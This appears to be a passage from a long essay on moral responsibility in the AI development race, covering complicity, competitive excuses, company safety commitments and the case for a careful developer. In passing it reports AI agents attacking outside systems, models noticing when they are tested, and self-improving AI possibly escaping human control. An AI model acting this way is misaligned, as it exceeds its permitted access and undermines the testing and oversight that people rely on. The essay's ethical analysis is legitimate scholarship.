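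The criteria apply to a particular wrong, so suppose a developer shortens its testing from twelve weeks to two to get ahead of a rival, exposing the public to a serious risk. The table covers the four recurring participants and a fifth, the company that supplies the developer's chips. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on disputed facts.

| | How essential? | How close? | Knew or should have known? | Shared the purpose? |
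|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Moderately* | Close | Yes | Partly* |
| Investor | Very* | Very close | Yes | Mostly |
| Saver | Hardly at all* | Distant | Hardly | No |
| Subscriber | Hardly at all* | Distant | A little* | No |
| Chip supplier | Very* | In between | In general terms* | Partly* |

The researcher built the model that the company is rushing out, and knows what short tests can miss. The better the substitute the company could have found, the less essential the researcher's work was. The last entry depends on the researcher's motives, since the researcher may want the company to win and still hate the shorter tests.

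The investor's early money was more essential if no one else would have provided it, and the money is hard to take back now. The investor also reads the internal reports and wants the company to win. If the board voted on the cut and the investor supported it, "complicit" is too weak a word, because the investor helped make the decision.

The dispute about the saver is over how much share prices affect a developer's plans. A saver can want a pension to grow without wanting shorter tests. Many decisions by other people separate the saver from the tests, and the saver would learn nothing about the tests by looking up the fund's holdings.

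The subscriber's money reaches the developer more directly, but 20 dollars a month matters only if the developer depends on subscription income. The subscriber wants a useful assistant, not shorter tests. People can reasonably disagree about how much an ordinary customer ought to find out.

The chip supplier is essential if the developer has no good alternative. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes a stricter view: someone who sells a gun for a murder is complicit even if the killer could have bought one elsewhere, because the seller provided a key ingredient. But that seller knows what the gun is for, while a chip supplier may know nothing about its customers' testing. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people who develop AI systems are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, even unintended ones. If the same standard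 applies to suppliers, they may be responsible when they could have foreseen that hurried customers would cut corners. The supplier sells more chips when everyone hurries, but its sales don't depend on anyone skipping a test, and its managers may or may not be aiming for a faster race.

### Whether there is a wrong at all

The table assumes that the developer acted wrongly. *How Reasons Make Law* points out that a charge of complicity always assumes wrongdoing, and that people should want to be "complicit" in good acts. Defenders of fast development could therefore accept every entry and conclude that the investor deserves the most credit for speeding up cures.

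A critic can avoid part of this dispute by focusing on a narrower wrong, such as a developer hiding failed test results from a regulator. People who want faster progress can agree that this is wrong. But few people contribute to any particular concealment, and the saver and the subscriber probably do not. To accuse them of complicity, the critic has to object to the pace of development itself, and no theory of complicity can establish that the pace is wrong.

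### When everyone is complicit

*Complicity at a distance* quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt: "Where all are guilty, nobody is". Thompson made the same objection, that blaming a whole group treats good and bad choices alike. Hormio counts around a billion high emitters as complicit in climate change.

Arendt's warning is a good reason not to stop at "we are all complicit in the AI race". Accomplices are not equally guilty just because there are many of them. A board member who votes to limit testing to two weeks can't reduce their blame by pointing to ten million subscribers. Each subscriber's share of the responsibility may be so small that there is little point in blaming them for it.

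## What competition excuses, and who must change its rules

A board member who voted to cut testing from twelve weeks to two may admit to knowing the risks but argue that the company had no choice, because its rivals would otherwise have taken its customers and then its best staff. Whether competition excuses a company that abandons caution depends on what it stood to lose, how it got into that position and who bears the risk.

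### Threats, storms and lost customers

Criminal law has two pleas of this kind. Duress excuses people who did wrong because someone threatened them, and necessity justifies choosing the lesser of two evils. English courts accept duress only if the threat was of death or serious injury and the person had no reasonable way to escape it, and they never accept it for murder. A shopkeeper who robs a bank to save the shop has no defence, so a developer that pleads fear for its market share would probably fail too. Ordinary morality is more flexible. Most people would forgive a clerk who backdates a form because his boss threatens to sack him, but few would forgive him for faking a lift's safety certificate.

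The plea is also weaker if the person could have foreseen the pressure. In *R v Sharp* (1987), the defendant had joined a gang that robbed post offices. He said he tried to pull out when he saw the guns, and that another robber then threatened to blow his head off. The gang went on to kill a sub-postmaster. The Court of Appeal upheld Sharp's conviction for manslaughter because he had joined voluntarily and knew the others might put pressure on him.

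Many founders of AI companies entered the competition knowing that it could make them less cautious. Founding an AI company is not a crime, but founders also put pressure on others, and so help create the threat they cite as an excuse. A junior employee who joined last year can more credibly say that the pressure was already there.

People who damage someone else's property out of necessity can still owe compensation, even if they were right to act. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the captain had been right to stay, but it made the shipowner pay because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. A developer that cuts its tests likewise protects itself by putting the public at risk. Even if it were justified in doing so, it would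 owe compensation to the people it harmed, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

A better argument from necessity is that someone worse would otherwise win. Amodei argues against a pause partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If slowing down would hand control of AI to a dictatorship, going faster might be the lesser evil. But this argument justifies only the speed needed to stay ahead of the dictatorship, so it does not explain why one San Francisco company needs to beat another by a month.

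### What the rules of a market permit

The philosopher Joseph Heath takes competition more seriously as a defence. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he compares business to sport. A boxer may punch an opponent, which would be assault in the street, and a shop may ruin the shop next door by charging less. People allow price competition because it usually benefits everyone else, by pushing firms to make what customers want at the lowest cost.

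Heath thinks this permission applies only where competition benefits the public. That requires prices to reflect real costs, and often they don't. A factory might not pay for the harm its smoke causes, or a seller may know about a defect that buyers can't see. Economists call these market failures. Lawmakers can't prevent every market failure, so Heath thinks firms have a moral duty not to profit from those that remain.

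Suppose a developer saves 10 million dollars by cutting ten weeks of tests, and that the cut adds one in a thousand to the chance of an accident that would do 50 billion dollars' worth of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 50 \text{ billion} = 50 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Skipping the tests makes the developer 10 million dollars richer and everyone else 50 million poorer on average. If the developer had to pay for the risk, it would keep the tests. On Heath's view, its 10 million is an unfair gain, like a point a boxer wins by punching after the bell.

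Unlike boxers, AI companies often have no referee. If only one firm follows an unwritten rule, it may go bankrupt and leave the market to firms that ignore the rule. Demanding that sacrifice seems unfair, and the public may gain nothing from it. Most people accept similar reasoning about other shared burdens. For example, a fisherman who keeps to a voluntary catch limit while everyone else empties the lake will lose his living without saving the fish.

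Competitive pressure is a good excuse when the harm is modest and the firm's survival is really in doubt. It is much weaker when the firm would merely come second, and it fails when the harm is bad enough. In 2008, Chinese inspectors found the industrial chemical melamine in infant formula from 22 companies. Melamine made watered-down milk pass protein tests, which put honest suppliers at a disadvantage. About 300,000 children fell ill. A dairy could hardly have defended itself by pointing to the 21 others, because a firm that can survive only by poisoning children has to leave the market. The same applies to AI developers if they impose a risk that serious, so the dispute is again about how large the risk is.

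### Whether there is anything to win

"We would have lost" also assumes that winning is better than losing. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, questioned this in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build AI that nobody can control may be the AI, in which case the company that built it loses along with everyone else. Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint too, and less carefully.

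Grace thought the right choice depends on facts not conveyed by the word "race", including how much danger each additional competitor adds and how bad it is to come second. Suppose winning is worth 100 to Firm A and a disaster is worth 0. If A holds back, Firm B wins, with a 10% chance of disaster. If A races too, each firm wins half the time, and the chance of disaster rises to $p$.

If coming second is worth 40, holding back is worth $0.9 \times 40 = 36$ to A, while racing is worth $(1-p) \times 70$. Racing is then better for A unless $p$ is above about 49%. But if coming second is worth 90, holding back is worth 81 and racing is worth $(1-p) \times 95$, so racing is worse for A once $p$ is above about 15%. A company that believes its own warnings about AI and expects that its rivals would share the benefits widely may therefore have no selfish reason to race.

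The race may still be real despite this argument. Firms do lose money by coming second, and their leaders disagree about how much danger an extra competitor adds. If a rival's system would be just as dangerous whatever A did, the risk of disaster would give A no reason to slow down. The example also counts only what A stands to lose. With a second prize of 40 and a $p$ of 45%, A does better by racing, even though this raises everyone else's chance of disaster from 10% to 45%. Competition explains A's choice in that case, but it doesn't give the public a reason to accept it.

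### What a company owes when stopping alone would achieve nothing

Pessimists about unilateral restraint think that a firm that stopped would only change whose model caused the disaster. Even if they are right, the firm might still owe the public several things that don't require it to stop.

One option is a conditional commitment. Five developers could each promise to test for twelve weeks as soon as the other four make the same promise and outsiders can check that they keep it. If one refuses, the others have given up nothing. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did therefore has little reason to refuse, and refusing would be some evidence that it never wanted to slow down.

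A company that makes a conditional commitment can choose a condition that will never be met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival fit this description. Such a promise would be worth much more if an outside party made that judgment.

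Rivals also need to be able to check whether a firm is keeping its word. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. He described this as the key step for verifying any later agreement, and he has since said the evaluators have begun work. Giving this access unilaterally is useful even if slowing down unilaterally is not, because it lets others trust a later promise. Amodei also warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

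Disclosure helps for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing such figures gives a firm's rivals useful information, but it sets the firm back much less than stopping would.

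Finally, a firm that blames the rules for its conduct shouldn't fight attempts to improve them. Heath argues that businesses have a duty not to oppose regulation that corrects market failures. It is hard to use competition as an excuse for ignoring this duty, since a law that binds every competitor doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. A foreign rival may be outside the law's reach, however, which is why companies so often mention China. A company can reasonably oppose a badly drafted bill, but if it opposes every bill, it helps create the conditions it uses as an excuse.

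### Anthropic's decision in February

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, even if its competitors did not, unless it could put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this version with one without this commitment.

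Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, external reviews, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company was more direct with journalists, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

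The image of the mast comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. The comparison suggests a problem with the company's reasoning, since a promise to stop is most useful when stopping has become hard. Anthropic's leaders could foresee in 2023 that their rivals would keep going, so strong competition is a poor reason for dropping a promise meant to help the company resist it.

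Anthropic has a better defence if it argues that a promise is worth keeping only when it does some good. If pausing alone would not have made the public safer, people outside the company lost little protection when the promise disappeared. The company had also revised the policy several times before, so careful readers knew it could change. But people may have relied on the promise when they decided to work for Anthropic or to trust it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. This harms everyone, because companies that don't believe each other's promises can't rely on conditional ones either.

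Anthropic's later conduct makes it harder to believe that unilateral restraint is pointless. In November, without waiting for its rivals, it put off the next round of training and adopted a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference roughly shows how much caution the company thinks it can exercise alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

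### Limits that everyone would share

OpenAI also slowed down alone. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the incident in which its agents attacked outside systems and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said its pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meanwhile raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting.

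On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended competition, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power. But they also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind.

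The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $L$ is the model's average loss, meaning the average of $-\ln p$ over the probabilities $p$ that it gave to the words that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores a few days before the proposal. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

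Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures in return and offering to collaborate. He agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. Companies train a model first on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems, and perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan argued that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit, use the saved computing power for the second, and produce a model much better at hacking with the same perplexity score.

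Kaplan's objection is strong, but a company that wanted no limits could make it too. Every measure has faults, so each firm could go on improving the measure while it trained the next model. Both companies published figures their rivals could use, which suggests that they are doing more than stalling. But Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These omissions are serious, since a limit without a penalty leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place.

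Karpf asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, particularly when the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts recruits and its rivals copy its good practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but he thinks even the best company's precautions are inadequate, so the public gets too little safety to make up for the extra speed.

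Outsiders can also judge what a company wants by its lobbying. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of OpenAI executives' part in Leading the Future, a political group that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, and described Brockman as a major donor. In late 2025, the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws, including the RAISE Act. The company may have changed its mind, and its executives' donations are not company policy. But someone who asks for common rules and also pays for campaigns against the legislators who write them can't easily claim that competition left them no choice.

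### Young's duty to change the structure

Even if every company behaved decently within the present rules, the race could go on. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described a similar situation in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment when a developer buys the building. Sandy needs a car to get to work from the places she can afford. She spends her savings on one, then can't pay the three months' rent a new landlord wants as a deposit, and she and her two children face homelessness. The landlords, the estate agents and the developer have all obeyed the law and treated her politely. Young thought that Sandy still suffers an injustice, and that it comes from the structure all these people maintain by going about their business.

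Blame usually singles out a wrongdoer and absolves everyone else. Young called this the liability model and did not want to abolish it, but for structural injustice she added a social connection model, under which everyone who takes part in producing an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can fulfil it only by acting with others, since no single landlord can fix a housing market.

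Young did not think that everyone must do the same amount. She suggested four considerations for deciding what a person should do:

- **Power** is influence over the structure. An investor with a board seat has a great deal, and can press the company to support a common testing standard.
- **Privilege** is benefiting from the structure. The saver whose fund rises with AI shares has some, and can better afford the cost of reform than someone who has no savings.
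- **Interest** is having a stake in change. Young thought that victims share the responsibility too, because they often understand the problem best and lose most if nothing happens.
- **Collective ability** is belonging to a group that can already act together. Researchers who have signed a joint statement, or employees with a union, don't have to start from nothing.

Young's account suits the AI race because it gives savers and subscribers something to do without treating them as wrongdoers. It also answers the complaint that one person can't stop the race, since Young never asked anyone to do it alone. Companies have a fairly definite duty to make conditional offers, let outsiders verify them, and support enforceable laws.

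But Young's model can make it too easy to excuse the powerful. Nobody in Sandy's story does anything wrong, but a developer that hides a failed test has done wrong in the ordinary sense, and describing it as one participant in an unjust structure would obscure that. Young's distinction allows for this, because the liability model still applies to people who break reasonable rules. Young's own model applies to the race only if the race is unjust, which supporters of fast progress deny.

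### Nussbaum's objection

Young wanted to keep blame out of her model because she thought that people who feel accused become defensive and argue about their innocence instead of organising. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, doubted that blame can be kept out. Suppose that in January a company has a responsibility to help bring about a common testing law, and by December it has done nothing. Young would say that the company still has a responsibility for the future. Nussbaum would add that it is now to blame for the past year, because otherwise it could neglect its duty every year without ever being at fault.

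Young did allow others to criticise people who do nothing, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight the word "blame" carries. Nussbaum still seems right about the logic. If I had a duty, could have done it and had no excuse, I am at fault for not doing it. (A duty that nobody could ever be at fault for neglecting would look more like a suggestion.)

The objection is stronger for some participants than for others. Young's duties are loose, and it is hard to say exactly when a subscriber who skipped a public meeting failed in one. A board member has a few clear opportunities each year to fulfil them, such as a vote on whether the company will support a bill, and anyone can see afterwards how they used them. Competition is a weak excuse for neglecting this kind of duty, because supporting a rule that would also bind competitors rarely puts a company out of business.

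### Structures of sin

Catholic teaching on harmful structures gives blame a more central role than Young does. Pope John Paul II wrote in *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984) that social sin is the accumulation of many personal sins. He included the sins of people who cause or exploit an evil, people who could limit it but fail to do so out of laziness, fear or indifference, and people who use the supposed impossibility of changing the world as an excuse. In *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987) he called the results "structures of sin", which grow stronger and lead to further sins. He singled out two attitudes behind them, the all-consuming desire for profit and the thirst for power.

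Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, discusses structures of sin, responsibility at every stage, and the race to develop AI. This approach shares Young's view that responsibility extends well beyond the person who made the final mistake. But Young's structures can arise from the actions of people who have done nothing wrong, while John Paul II's begin with somebody's sin, even if later participants can hardly see whose it was.

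If an executive said that the race can't be stopped, Young would ask what the executive can do now, and with whom. John Paul II would ask that too, and also whether the executive had tried to slow the race before deciding that it was impossible.

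## Developers: executives, researchers and safety staff

Even an executive who says that nobody can stop the race could slow down their own company, while someone who answers its customer emails could not. An employee's responsibility depends on their authority, knowledge and specialised skill, and on how easily they could leave.

### Four jobs at one company

| | Authority over the pace | Knowledge of the danger | Hard to replace? | Free to leave? |
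|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | A great deal | A great deal, much of it second-hand | Fairly | Yes |
| Frontier researcher | Little beyond their own projects | A great deal | Often | Usually |
| Safety researcher | Little, unless safety staff can block a release | The most detailed | Often | Usually |
| Support worker | None | About as much as a newspaper reader | No | Often not |

Responsibility probably depends most on authority, because authority determines what a person could have done differently. A chief executive can order ten more weeks of tests, and the order stands unless the board overrules it. A researcher can only argue for the tests or refuse to work on the model without them. Some lawsuits against AI companies have also named executives personally.

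A refusal to do the work achieves more when the person is hard to replace. The company can replace a support worker within weeks, but when a scarce specialist withdraws, the whole field may lose much of the work that person would have done. Staying is also more of a choice for people who can easily leave. A researcher with savings and three job offers can hardly claim to be trapped. A colleague on an American H-1B work visa who quits usually has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, and a support worker may lose an apartment after one missed pay cheque.

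Awareness of the risks seems to increase with rank. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the people with the most power to slow AI development are also the least able to claim they didn't know the risks. But this is one insider's impression, and junior staff may just be less willing to talk about their fears.

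A support worker can also have more responsibility than the chief executive for acting on a particular fact. If a customer reports that the assistant helped someone plan an attack, the support worker may be the first person at the company to know. The support worker then has a clear duty to pass the message on, and the chief executive has an excuse for not acting until they hear about it.

### What experts owe

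In 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in a memo that a faulty seal could cost lives. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly had a stronger duty to speak up than an accountant at the same company who had only heard rumours. He understood the seals, and the astronauts couldn't check them. Similar reasons apply to people who train AI models, who can see dangers that others can't and whose models the public can't inspect. Engineers' professional codes generally require them to put public safety first. Most AI researchers have no licence and have signed no such code, but the public relies on them just as much.

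A researcher doesn't necessarily escape the duty by never asking about the tests. People who are well placed to find out are often to blame for not looking, as the cook who didn't read the label was. This is also a reply to the objection that the duty punishes people for learning things.

Safety researchers also have duties that come from their jobs. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer does worse than a sunbather who ignores one, partly because other people stopped watching the water when they saw the lifeguard. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *evhub's shortform* that one of his team's core responsibilities was to identify places where the company might be making a safety mistake. If a team like that goes quiet, it misleads colleagues, who will assume it found nothing.

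### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in several posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, so his job was much like the frontier researcher's. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

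In a thread quoted at length by NDTV, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI did not understand how much was at stake. People at Anthropic did, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He thought a gamble like this "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", a short form of the replacement argument, or call for different conditions.

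Coxon's accusations against Anthropic were milder than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

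He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company, as critics often suspect when AI researchers talk about doom. He still holds shares in OpenAI but criticised it just as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong, and four months is a short time in which to judge a company.

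Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and he kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

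Some people reject the premise that the two men share. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) considers that scenario a fantasy, though he defends Coxon against personal attacks. He thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people at the two companies believe, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise. That seems right. Someone who has trained models for years can learn that the models now notice when they are being tested, which Coxon called a daily fact of the work. That experience is much less useful for judging whether humanity will survive, so Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

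But Hubinger, like anyone who shares his estimate, has to act on it. Two people at the same company held nearly the same view of the danger and made opposite decisions. The company's main argument for existing is relevant to which of them was right.

### The case for a careful developer

That argument has three premises:

1. Powerful AI will be built soon, whatever any one company does.
2. The outcome will be better if a more careful company is at the front.
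3. A company can stay at the front only by racing.
4. So a careful company is justified in racing.

Amodei makes a subtler version of the argument. In September he argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. In November he wrote that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" by sharing safety methods, informing the public and starting a race to the top. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he accepts that his strategy works better for the company in the lead, so his argument still depends on something like the third premise.

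The first premise is partly a prediction about people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable", while Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Societies sometimes decline to pursue a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. But cloning people was never worth trillions of dollars, so it would be rash to expect the same restraint with AI.

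The premise is weaker on when powerful AI will arrive than on whether it will. Amodei himself argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, it matters a lot whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2029, even if it is certain to arrive. A careful company that brings the date forward by six months would then lose a good part of the benefit its care was meant to provide.

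The second premise has to include this cost. Suppose that the risk of disaster is $r$ if a reckless company leads and $c$ if a careful one does, that the careful company has a chance $q$ of leading, and that its presence speeds up the race enough to add $a$ to the risk whoever wins. The careful company makes the world safer only if

$$q(r - c) > a.$$

If $r$ is 20%, $c$ is 12% and $q$ is one half, the company lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, before counting the risk added by extra speed. The world is better off with the company if that speed adds 2 points, but worse off if it adds 5. Amodei would add that a good example also makes the rivals safer. If it cuts their risk from 20% to 17%, the company can add up to 5.5 points through speed before it does more harm than good.

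Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but there is some evidence on each side. After Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, which is roughly what Amodei's theory predicts. But OpenAI's founders were worried in 2015 about what Google might do with powerful AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more safety-minded company. Each attempt to put careful people in front added another competitor. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally suggests that the race can also change a careful company.

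The third premise treats keeping up and pulling ahead as the same thing. Safety researchers may need access to the most capable models to study them, which gives a careful company a reason to keep up, but not to release the best model in the world. Amodei says his strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead. A lead also helps safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, and a company that postpones this every year is just racing.

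Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the careful company can also show that it has seriously tried to stop anyone from racing. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a bus full of passengers, and a slightly less drunk man takes the wheel from him. The passengers are safer as a result, but if the second man could have thrown the keys into a river, or had a good chance of persuading the first to wait for a taxi, he has a poor defence when he crashes.

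### Risking other people's lives

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI developers have no right to gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth without their consent. His objection applies even if the gamble is a good one, just as a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation is very likely to succeed.

If every risk required consent, nobody could drive past a pedestrian. People accept such risks because they are small, most people both impose and benefit from them, and a legislature has set limits. A 10% chance of extinction, Hubinger's figure, is different. In a population of about 8.2 billion, it means 820 million expected deaths. Spread evenly over a decade, it is about 1% a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 a year, and such an accident might not kill anyone.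 Hubinger's figure covers the whole industry, so one company adds only part of it. But a company that added a hundredth of it would still exceed what regulators tolerate from a reactor, because the probability would be about the same and the harm far greater.

People who would die of diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to a delay either. This is a serious reply, since some of them will certainly die. But most people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than being slow to rescue them, and a patient willing to take a desperate risk for a cure usually can't impose that risk on other people.

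Eight billion people can't each give consent, so the nearest substitute is a decision by governments that answer to them. That may be what Coxon had in mind when he objected to launching the gamble from a company's Slack. His objection is about who decides, so better safety work inside the company would not resolve it. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and a company that believes this should be willing to accept a decision it doesn't like.

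### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the careful-developer argument and on Anthropic, the company that relies on it most. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement has more than 1,000 signatures, and that Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after it was published, raising more than 81 billion dollars at a valuation of 1.5 trillion.

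The signers include Kutz and McMahan, two of the philosophers whose work on shared wrongdoing is discussed earlier. They also include AI safety researchers who want a pause and accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible. These people can't all object to the same thing, but they can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved. A few of them work for or have founded other AI companies, which gives them an interest in saying so.

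Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge needn't involve a lie. A company might honestly believe that self-improving AI is dangerous but coming anyway, and that a careful company should get there first. But a company that builds something only because others would build it worse should be relieved if everyone stopped. Investors who paid for that advantage would not be, and once they own shares they can expect the company to consider their interests.

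The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and it does not claim that Anthropic is worse than they are. This limits what it can prove against the careful-developer argument, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than the others. The statement more directly challenges the trust that Anthropic gains from calling itself careful. If engineers join and the public relaxes because of a company's reputation for safety, that reputation has to be judged by what safety requires rather than by comparison with unsafe rivals.

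In an essay published the same month, Amodei gives the company's general answer to such charges. He admits to many mistakes, thinks the company's record supports its strategy overall, and writes that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be easier to trust if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind, and let someone who owns no shares in it decide whether that evidence existed.

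### Whether safety work makes things worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that some of the work safety researchers do may increase the danger. They assume that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. Similarly, a climber who is bound to fall is better off falling early, because good equipment only lets them fall from higher up.

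Another problem is that small accidents can be useful warnings. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, 2025) describes several ways humanity might survive powerful AI, one of which is that people ban further progress. If it would take accidents to persuade them, someone who prevents small accidents may also prevent the ban.

Critics of the argument against safety work can deny that failure is inevitable. Suppose that an AI system without safety work is certain to fail while its power is still modest, doing 10 units of harm. With safety work, it becomes powerful enough that a failure would do 100 units, but it fails only with probability $f$. The expected harm is then $100f$ units, so safety work reduces it if $f$ is below 10% and increases it if $f$ is above 10%. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are pessimistic about alignment, including those who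 work on it.

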